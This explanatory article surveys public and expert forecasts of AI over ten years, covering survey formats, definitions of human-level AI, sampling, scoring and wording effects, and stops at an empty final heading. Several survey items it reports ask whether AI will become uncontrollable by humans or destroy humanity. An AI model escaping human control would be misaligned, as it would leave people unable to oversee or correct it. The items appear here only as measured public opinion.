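# What the public expects of AI over the next ten years, and how earlier technologies shape those expectations

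## What a public forecast of AI is and how it is collected

A public forecast of AI is an answer, usually to a survey, about what AI will be able to do or bring about by some later date. Most are lay forecasts, made by people with no training in computer science or forecasting. The horizon is the time between the answer and the date it concerns, so a question asked in 2026 about 2036 has a horizon of ten years. Sociologists, polling companies and forecasting institutes collect these forecasts, and their methods differ so much that two surveys about "human-level" AI may have little in common except that term.

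It is plausible that public forecasts of AI matter, but there is little evidence that they do. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, a survey of Swedes, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) argue that beliefs about timing affect whether people adopt a technology, where they invest and what they choose to study. They add that governments will find it harder to make rules if experts see dangerous systems coming and the public expects them much later. They offer no data for either claim. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In their survey, experts strongly favored targeted measures such as worker retraining, while the general public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. They link these preferences to the groups' forecasts, but experts and the public differ in many other ways, so the survey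 doesn't show whether changing a person's forecast would change the policies that person supports.

### Capabilities, effects and attitudes

A person can expect AI to write better software than most programmers by 2036, expect most programmers to keep their jobs, and still wish that nobody had built AI. Polls tend to combine all three as "views on AI", but each needs its own question.

In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* survey, YouGov asked respondents how AI will compare in ten years with people who translate languages, create software or predict the weather professionally. This question is almost purely about capability. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked about an effect, namely whether AI will lead to a very large increase in unemployment. Pollsters usually measure attitudes by asking about support. In *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report on American opinion,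 Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 people how strongly they supported or opposed building machines that outperform humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. They asked separately how likely such machines were and how good or bad they would be for humanity.

Answers to that last question combine a forecast with a value judgment, since two people who expect the same future may disagree about whether it is good. The answers correlated at 0.69 with support for building the machines, so each accounts for about 48% of the variation in the other (0.69²).

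An AI capability can also exist long before it has much effect on society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. They note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but that software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Karger and colleagues similarly found that their experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they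 held different views of what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they expected it at different times. A poll about jobs is therefore weak evidence of what people think machines will be able to do.

### Three ways of asking

To use an invented example, a pollster might ask, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a robot that can cook dinner from scratch in a stranger's kitchen will exist by the end of 2036?" The respondent gives a probability for a fixed date. Zhang and Dafoe used this format, with horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years.

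The pollster could instead fix the probability and ask, "By what year will there be a 50 percent chance that such a robot exists?" Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked when the chance of human-level machines would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The answer options ran from 2025 to "after 2100" and "never".

Forecasts can differ depending on whether people are asked for the probability of an event by a fixed year or the year by which it reaches a fixed probability, though in principle both formats give the same curve of probability against time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) gave each format to a random half of the AI researchers they surveyed. The date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

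The third format is "Will such a robot ever exist? If so, when?" Fors Connolly and colleagues used it, starting with a yes-or-no question and then offering those who said yes six time bands, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". This format is the easiest to answer but loses the most information. The share of people who expect something can't be read as the probability that it will happen. If 100 people each think the robot has a 40 percent chance of ever existing, they will say 40 percent when asked for a probability, but all of them can sensibly answer no to the yes-or-no question, and the headline becomes "nobody expects a cooking robot".

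Some surveys combine formats, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, proven forecasters and members of the American public. In the wave that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, panelists first gave the probability of a milestone before 2100 and then the year they would expect it if it happened at all. The two answers have to be read together. If someone gives the milestone an 80 percent chance of happening, and a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050 if it happens at all, their overall probability for 2050 is 40 percent, not 50.

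When LEAP asks about a quantity rather than an event, respondents give three values: one they think has a 25 percent chance of being too high, one with a 50 percent chance, and one with a 75 percent chance. This is harder for respondents, but it may be worth the effort. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, people answered 36 questions both by giving probabilities and by giving values at fixed probabilities. The fixed-probability answers measured forecasting skill more consistently and needed fewer questions to do it.

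### What counts as human-level AI

Most long-range questions are about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or artificial general intelligence (AGI). HLMI roughly means machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than people, and AGI means AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Both terms are loosely defined. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in circulation, and the surveys differ on which tasks count and which humans the machine is compared with.

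| Survey | Term | What the machine must do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | HLMI | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
| Zhang and Dafoe | HLMI | Almost all tasks that are economically relevant today | Better than today's median human at each task |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | Every task, unaided | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | AGI (the authors' label) | All types of jobs, by computers or robots | As well as humans |
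| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |

For lay respondents, the biggest difference between the tests is probably whether they require physical work. A system that argues better than most lawyers but cannot fix a tap could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test and would fail the Swedish one. Which questions respondents find hard will depend on whether they picture a robot or a chatbot. The Institute counts its milestone as reached when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists.

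### Who answers

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited 4,046 randomly chosen Swedish adults, and 1,026 answered. The researchers concede that respondents may know or care more about AI than those who didn't reply. American pollsters often draw on a standing panel instead. The research organization NORC recruited about 7,000 households for its panel in 2015 from around 60,000 sampled addresses and can survey its panelists repeatedly, according to its *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview*.

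An opt-in sample consists of volunteers. Walsh's 548 lay respondents were readers of the news site The Conversation who followed a link in an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. About 85 percent of the site's readers have a degree, so the sample was very unlike a cross-section of the public. The timing was also poor for asking how fast AI is moving, because the respondents had just been reading about an AI success.

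Pollsters can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which counts answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. According to *Appendix A* of Zhang and Dafoe's report, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for their survey, matched them down to 2,000 who resembled the population in gender, age, race and education, and then weighted those. Weighting makes estimates less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey reached 1,330 adults with a design effect of 1.68, making it about as precise as a simple random sample of 790, with a margin of error near 3.5 percentage points. Weighting also corrects only for traits that pollsters measured. If enthusiasm for gadgets makes people more likely to join a panel, matching their age and education won't remove that bias.

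LEAP's public forecasts may be more considered than those of the public at large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of some 1,400 people, weighted to resemble the American population. Most were drawn from participants who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The median member spent 29 minutes on a survey, which most citizens would not do. The more accurate members did not expect systematically more or less AI progress than the less accurate ones.

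LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Most earned the title by ranking in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Their record comes from geopolitical questions, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to distant, unprecedented events.

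### Medians and scores

Surveys that ask for dates nearly always report the median, or middle answer. Suppose five people expect a milestone in 2030, 2034, 2040, 2070 and never. These answers can't be averaged because one of them is "never", but their median is 2040. A median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. LEAP's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 9 percent or less and another quarter expected 30 percent or more.

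Summary statistics can also hide how many people are undecided. Zhang and Dafoe generally replaced "don't know" with the average answer when they computed theirs. YouGov instead reports the share of respondents who were "not sure", which was 18 percent when it asked how AI would compare with professionals at creating software.

Scoring has to wait for the date. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of everything a person calls 70 percent likely, about 70 percent should come true. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly, as the average squared gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

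$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If someone gives four milestones chances of 90, 70, 60 and 20 percent, and only the first two happen, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.125. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Those answers would have been perfectly calibrated, since half the milestones happened, but they would not have shown which milestones were more likely.

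The rule gives people the best expected score when they report what they believe. Lower scores are better, and a person who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. LEAP ties prizes to rules of this kind because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, people who gain nothing from being accurate may use a survey to express what they want instead of what they expect. Most public polls offer no such reward, and many of their questions have no clear outcome to score, such as those that ask about "a very large increase in unemployment" without saying how large. Even a precise answer can be uninformative by itself, since a forecast of "50 percent by 2030" scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

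### Two meanings of anchoring

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean two different things, and both may shape forecasts of AI. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it to mean the influence of a number already in mind on a later estimate. AI surveys often show people such numbers. Before LEAP's respondents forecast the share of work hours that AI would assist, they saw a current value of 2 percent, though a later version of the same source implies about 4 percent. Because every respondent saw the same figure, we can't tell whether it lowered their forecasts.

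The social psychologist Serge Moscovici described how people make sense of a strange new thing by putting it in a category they already have. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of robot may picture hands and factory floors, while someone who thinks of it as a computer program may picture screens and typing. Expectations formed this way need not include a number.

One hypothesis, based on anchoring in Moscovici's sense, is that people forecast AI by drawing on earlier technologies. They might think of the industrial robot or the smartphone, for example, and expect AI to have similar abilities, meet similar obstacles and arrive at a similar speed. The best direct test would be an experiment that reminds a random half of respondents of a technology that spread quickly and the other half of one that stalled, then asks everyone the same question about AI. If the first group expected faster progress,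 that would support the hypothesis, but it would show only that a comparison can change a forecast, not that people make such comparisons unprompted.

To learn which comparisons people make unprompted, researchers need people's own explanations. LEAP's participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three waves, up to 1.1 million of them from the public, though people may have come up with these reasons after choosing a number. Some LEAP questions can't show unprompted comparisons. In one, panelists place AI on a scale that already includes credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

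The hypothesis would be less plausible if people who name different source technologies gave the same forecasts, or if their forecasts correlated more strongly with something else, such as the wording of the question, films and news, personal experience with chatbots, difficulty grasping repeated doubling, or general optimism about technology.

Confirming it would not show that the public reasons badly, either. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value for AGI, because nothing like it has happened before, but they still use the electrification of factories to explain why AGI's effects might lag.

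## What the public expects AI to do within five and ten years

Pollsters seldom ask people what AI will do by a particular date. Most ask how people feel about AI or what they expect of it in general. The Pew Research Center, for example, asked Americans about AI's impact over the next twenty years but, as Murphy and colleagues point out, named no measurable outcome. The few researchers who asked for dates got very different answers for different capabilities.

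### Early forecasts of human-level machines

In 2018 the American public expected human-level machines much sooner than AI researchers did. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, reported in *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave such machines a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. The required tasks included asking the "subtle common-sense questions" that a travel agent would ask, but not work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

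Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 70 percent or more. The median of 54 percent is also inexact. Zhang and Dafoe generally assigned undecided respondents the average answer, which was also 54 percent, so the median may be one of those assigned answers. A safer summary is that Americans saw roughly even odds of HLMI within ten years.

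AI researchers had given a much later date than the American public. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. Zhang and Dafoe combined the American answers by the same method and got 2026. Walsh found a smaller gap, with a median date of 2039 among lay readers and 2061 among experts.

The gap between Americans and Grace's researchers may come partly from the definitions, since the researchers were asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains much, partly because their 2017 pilot survey on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk gave similar results. The median respondent in the pilot gave a 44 percent chance of human-level AI by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037. But the pilot's definition required only "the intelligence of an average human being", so it can't show what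 Americans would have said about the researchers' harder target.

### What Swedes expect and what they rule out

Between June and October 2024, Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people in Sweden whether the development of AI would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". About 72 percent said it would not, and 13 percent expected it within ten years. Far more, 57 percent, expected very significant medical advances within the same period.

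| Development | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 22% | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 9% | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 13% | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 7% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | 5% | 13% | 15% | 72% |
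| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3% | 10% | 25% | 66% |

The "within 10 years" column includes the people who answered "within 5 years". The figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities.

Among Swedes who did expect such machines, nearly half chose ten years or less, and fewer than a fifth chose more than 20. "More than 20 years" was the most popular answer only for uncontrollable superintelligence, among those who expected it at all. Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that respondents projected AGI beyond 20 years, but their table doesn't support this. Respondents disagreed mainly about whether machines would ever do all jobs, and much less about when.

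The questions also differ in how much AI would have to achieve. A single job that machines can't do would make "all types of jobs" false, while almost any medical progress might count as "very significant". Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that news about medical AI raised expectations too, and mention the Nobel Prize for the creators of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. The prize came near the end of the survey, so it probably didn't influence most respondents, though earlier news about AlphaFold may have.

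More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence at some point (34 percent) than expected machines that could do every job (28 percent). These answers can be consistent, because a machine might be more intelligent than any person and still be unable to do manual work such as bricklaying. Respondents may also have answered the two questions without comparing them.

However, respondents who gave an early date for one development tended to give early dates for the others they expected. Among those who expected both developments in a pair, the correlation between the two dates ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, and was highest for machines that do all jobs and superintelligence. This pattern could come from a general sense of how fast technology moves, which people may have learned from earlier technologies, or from a habit of picking early or late options in surveys.

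### Seventy-one predictions for the next ten years

In Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts how likely 71 developments were within ten years, in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. Each person rated 15 developments, chosen at random, on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from −100 to +100. These scores are not probabilities, since zero is the midpoint of the scale and each step is worth 40 points.

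The average score was 12.7 for the public and 25.2 for the experts, a difference of about a third of one step on the scale. Both groups leaned slightly toward expecting these developments. They also largely agreed about which ones were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73 between their average scores.

The public was most confident that AI would drive cars by itself (+69), that criminals would misuse it (+68) and that it would learn faster than humans (+61). The public least expected AI to help people have better relationships (−46), be a family member (−43) or have a sense of responsibility (−41). The table lists the four largest gaps in each direction.

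| In ten years, AI... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is humorous | −18 | +44 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +13 | +67 |
| improves our health | +20 | +69 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +39 | +87 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| leads to personal loneliness | +26 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |

The public's average ratings of the developments ran from −46 to +69, and the experts' from −76 to +91. Brauner and colleagues take the wider range as a sign that experts have a more nuanced view. The small number of experts does not account for the difference, because chance alone would scatter averages of about 25 ratings, the number each development received from experts, by only about 11 points.

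Laypeople probably disagreed more with each other about each development than the experts did, which pulled their averages toward the middle of the scale. They did not simply tick the middle, because their individual answers varied about as much as the experts' did.

This flattening explains some of the gaps in the table but not all. If the public's answers were only a flatter version of the experts', the public would have scored "destroys humanity" at about −43 instead of the actual −20, "leads to personal loneliness" at about −13 instead of +26, and "is humorous" at about +23 instead of −18. So the German public does seem to expect AI to cause more loneliness and be less humorous than experts do.

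The public scored 21 of the 71 developments higher than the experts did. Many of those are dramatic or threatening, such as AI that is omniscient or that considers humans a threat. The public scored the other 50 lower than the experts did, including many everyday uses. For example, the public's average score for AI that teaches students was +24, compared with the experts' +67, and for medical diagnosis the scores were +47 and +79.

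Among the German public, how much people expected to happen on average was almost unrelated to how positively they rated the developments, with a correlation of only 0.04. Among experts the correlation was 0.39. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI expected slightly more to happen, and so did those who saw more benefit. This counts against the idea that lay forecasts mostly reflect optimism about technology, although random differences in which 15 developments each person saw would weaken any correlation.

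The experts are a weaker standard of comparison than readers might assume. Brauner and colleagues found them through their own contacts and published email addresses, and most of the experts worked in Germany. Slightly more than half described their own knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed", and the rest considered themselves experts or recognized authorities.

### AI with subjective experience

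In the German survey, experts were much more certain than the public that AI would not become conscious. The two groups were closer together in a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). It asked about AI that can experience the world from its own point of view, for instance by seeing or by feeling pleasure and pain.

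The public's median estimates were a 5 percent chance that such an AI already existed, a 30 percent chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1, 25 and 70 percent. Other respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and the median answer was 2050 for both the public and the researchers. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, they found no significant difference between the public's predicted timing and the researchers'.

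Opinions varied widely around these medians. The public's average for 2024 was 16 percent, three times the median, so a minority must have thought it fairly likely that existing AI had subjective experience. The median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI would never have it, compared with 10 percent for the median researcher. According to Dreksler and colleagues, earlier surveys also found the public skeptical that current systems had subjective experience but open to the possibility that later ones would.

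Beliefs about machine feelings may also affect forecasts of what machines can do. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No listed capability had such a majority among the researchers. Someone who thinks that therapists must have feelings and machines can't has a reason to forecast that AI will never do the job, however good chatbots become. Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask when people expect AI therapists, so we can only guess that this belief delays their forecasts.

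### Forecasts for 2030

LEAP's questions have shorter horizons and outcomes that anyone can check. To build its public sample, the Forecasting Research Institute invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in its earlier studies through the online platform CloudResearch Connect. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, because the first round included too few of them. It weights the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party, and pays members of the public $8 per survey.

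The expert panel has 339 members, drawn from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. These are the two groups' median forecasts from the first three surveys in 2025, as Murphy and colleagues report them:

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% |
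| Best AI score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 15% | 25% |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. By August 2025, the best AI score had risen from 1 percent to 29 percent in a year, so the public expected progress to continue, but without another jump that large.

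The public expected driverless cars to provide 12 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. That is lower than the experts' forecast, but it would still be about 44 times the share in late 2024, which was 0.27 percent. Individual forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the public expecting 5 percent or less and another quarter expecting 29 percent or more.

The public predicted less AI progress than experts in 71 percent of the 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress, and predicted more in 21 percent. The two groups' predictions still overlapped heavily. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would predict more progress about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

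Superforecasters sometimes expect less from AI than the public does. Their median prediction for driverless cars was 8 percent, compared with the public's 12 percent. For AI-discovered drugs in 2040, however, they predicted 45 percent, far above both experts and the public.

The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of sales in 2027 than experts did, a similar share in 2030 and a smaller one in 2040. The public's forecast grows sixfold between 2027 and 2040, and the experts' grows about sixteenfold. So the public expected the share to grow more slowly than experts did, but didn't expect the drugs to arrive later.

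LEAP also described three possible states of AI in 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. For the rapid scenario, the public's average answer was 26 percent and the experts' was 23 percent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these figures are not probabilities of rapid progress. A person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 10 percent instead of zero. According to the post, many respondents probably misunderstood the question, and LEAP's team has since corrected its description of the results.

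Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They recruited 401 members of the public through the same online platform and asked them to estimate the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI in 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
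- In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a robot can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could match humans on cost and reliability, but it did not have to be in wide use. On average, the public gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 41, 41 and 18 percent. Economists gave them 39, 47 and 14 percent, so the public put slightly more weight on the slow and rapid scenarios. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent.

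The same people expected little economic change by 2030. The public's median forecast was for the economy to grow by 2.4 percent a year, the same as now, and for 62.0 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6 percent. When Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid progress, their median forecast for growth rose only to 3.5 percent, and the share of adults working or looking for work fell only to 60.6 percent. Economists also expected the economy to stay close to recent trends.

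This seems to conflict with the German survey, in which the public scored "destroys many jobs" at +46 and "creates many jobs" at −31. The methods may explain part of the difference. Karger and colleagues gave respondents historical data for each question, which may have kept their forecasts close to recent values. Their survey took eight hours on average, while the German respondents spent ten minutes on 15 developments and had no such data.

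Many members of the public also struggled with the task. Karger and colleagues checked each person's forecasts for consistency and removed some inconsistent ones. This may be why their results on labor force participation include 60 of the 69 economists but only 226 of the 401 members of the public.

The public differed from every other group in its forecast for care and service jobs in 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, it expected these jobs to shrink to 42 percent of the labor force, while economists expected them to grow to 57 percent. Economists tend to think in-person work will be hard to automate, and the public may be less convinced.

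LEAP's public panel barely changed its view of how important AI will be by 2040. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again in April and May 2026, its average rating, on a scale that goes up to 10, had risen by 0.07 points since the summer of 2025, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The public did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037, seven years later than the experts' forecast.

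### Age, education and knowledge of AI

Education is more clearly linked to what people expect than to when they expect it. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted their Swedish respondents into three groups by which developments the respondents thought would ever happen, leaving out the question about jobs.

The largest group, 47 percent, mostly expected benefits. Nearly everyone in it foresaw medical advances, and only about a fifth foresaw mass unemployment. A second group of 42 percent expected medical advances, but most of its members also expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable machines. The remaining 11 percent expected few effects of either kind, and only a third of them foresaw major medical advances.

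Swedes with some education beyond secondary school had 2.6 times the odds of less educated people of being in the first group rather than the third, and 1.7 times the odds of being in the first rather than the second. People who said they knew a lot about AI had 2.8 times the odds of being in the first group rather than the third, but self-reported knowledge made no clear difference to whether people expected harms alongside the benefits.

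Neither education nor gender correlated significantly with the dates people gave. Older people gave somewhat earlier dates for mass unemployment (a correlation of −0.13) and uncontrollable superintelligence (−0.19). People who rated their knowledge of AI highly gave somewhat later dates for superintelligence (0.14). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues tested 24 correlations, so we'd expect about one to look significant by chance. Older Swedes also rated their knowledge of AI lower, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age and knowledge.

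In Sweden, the dates given by older and younger people differ too little to give much support to the idea that people base their forecasts on the technologies they grew up with. This is a weak test, though, because a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old may both think of the smartphone.

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 US survey, the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than everyone else. Their median estimate of the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2028 was 50 percent, compared with 54 percent for the others. Both groups put the chance at 70 percent by 2038, but for 2068 the graduates said 73 percent and the others 88 percent. The graduates were closer to the rest of the public than to AI researchers, who put the chance at only 50 percent by 2061.

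### Soon, late or never

People mostly expect AI to get better soon at things it could already partly do when they were surveyed, such as driving, writing news, diagnosing illness and watching people. They give later dates, or none, for a machine that can do every job. They most doubt that AI will have human virtues, such as a sense of responsibility, moral behavior or a sense of humor. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 67 percent of the public also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, and on this question experts agreed.

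The public tends to expect less than experts do from AI in practical uses, and to see sweeping or frightening scenarios as more likely. The German answers show this most clearly, and the American ones point the same way, though the differences are small. The pattern is less clear for self-driving cars. The German public was more confident than experts that AI would drive cars by itself, while the American public expected fewer driverless rides than experts did. These results are not directly comparable, because the German question was about whether AI would drive at all and the American one was about how many rides it would provide.

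In 2018, the public expected AI to advance much faster than experts did. The surveys can't show whether the public has lost confidence since then, because nobody asked the 2018 question of the same kind of sample in 2025. The questions also changed, from whether machines would match humans to how much of a particular activity AI would take over. AI researchers, meanwhile, brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

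People in other countries may not expect the same things of AI as Americans, Swedes and Germans do. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries by Kelley and colleagues (2021), in which worry was more common in developed countries and excitement in developing ones. But that survey measured feelings, and in Germany, how much people liked AI was almost unrelated to how much they expected of it. The survey is therefore a poor basis for guessing what Indians or Nigerians expect AI to do.

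Some of these results fit the hypothesis that people reason from earlier technologies. People might expect driverless cars soon because they already know cars, and doubt that AI will be responsible or funny because no machine they have owned has been either. But by 2024 AI had already begun to do most of what they expect soon, so their forecasts could instead come from news about AI or from using it.

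## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

In 2018, Americans put the odds of human-level machines within ten years at roughly even. In 2024, 72 percent of Swedes said AI would never do all types of jobs as well as people. The two surveys differed in country, year and question, and a change of wording alone has shifted AI researchers' forecasts by decades.

### "Will it ever happen?"

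Fors Connolly and colleagues first asked a yes-or-no question, so the 72 percent may include both Swedes who thought such machines fairly likely and Swedes who thought them impossible.

Leaving out "never" as an answer can make forecasts earlier. Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans for the year by which AI had a 50 percent chance of having subjective experience. The median answer was 2050, but the researchers suspect that the dates were too early because respondents could not answer "never". When respondents were asked for the probability by a fixed year, the medians were 30 percent by 2034 and 60 percent by 2100. A straight line between these medians reaches 50 percent in about 2078, 28 years later than the 2050 answer.

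That line is only a rough guide, since the probability may rise quickly at first and then level off. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two formats. AI researchers gave much later dates for human-level AI when asked about fixed years, but it's unclear whether the public would too.

### Tasks and jobs

The largest known wording effect in AI forecasting comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. These are the years by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each:

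| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both questions were about what would be feasible, so laws and customers' preference for human staff should not have affected the answers. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. A nurse's job may involve more than any list of tasks would include, but it's hard to see what the list could leave out that machines would need another 69 years to do.

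The wording matters less for the near future. In 2023, the researchers gave a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037, only ten years later.

The Swedish question was about jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their respondents more skeptical. A respondent who says "never" may hold a similar view to a researcher who says 2116. But nobody asked the Swedish respondents about tasks, so we don't know whether asking about tasks instead of jobs would change the public's answers as much as it changes researchers' answers.

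### Numbers that suggest an answer

In the classic experiment on numerical anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 for some participants and 65 for others. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel moved the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36 percent as much. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

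Replications have mostly used numbers that look more relevant than a spin of a wheel. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a later anchoring study with 6,344 people in 36 samples. For one question, they told some participants that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, then asked for the distance. On all four questions, people who saw the higher number gave higher estimates, and the effects were larger than in the original study.

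Arbitrary numbers seem to have less influence, at least on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* that such numbers had very little effect on how people valued ordinary goods and none on how they valued lotteries.

Pollsters show respondents numbers that look relevant, so their surveys resemble the distance question more than the wheel. In LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours, for example, respondents saw a current value of 2 percent instead of the correct 4.1 percent. If this number influenced them as strongly as the wheel did, the correct figure would have raised their forecasts by less than one percentage point (0.36 × 2.1). But the public's median forecast was 10 percent, five times the value shown. If people reached it by assuming that use would grow fivefold, the correct figure would have led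 them to forecast about 20 percent.

Response scales can have a similar effect. Schwarz and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked Germans how much television they watched each day. The share who reported more than two and a half hours was 16 percent when that was the highest option and the lowest was "up to half an hour", but 38 percent when the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". People seem to assume that the middle of a scale is normal.

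Wording had an even larger effect in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. Yarrow Bouchard describes it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The median answer was 5 percent when the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The gap probably reflects how badly people handle tiny probabilities more than it reflects a problem with AI forecasts in general, a point one of LEAP's authors also made in reply to Bouchard.

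### When 50 percent means "don't know"

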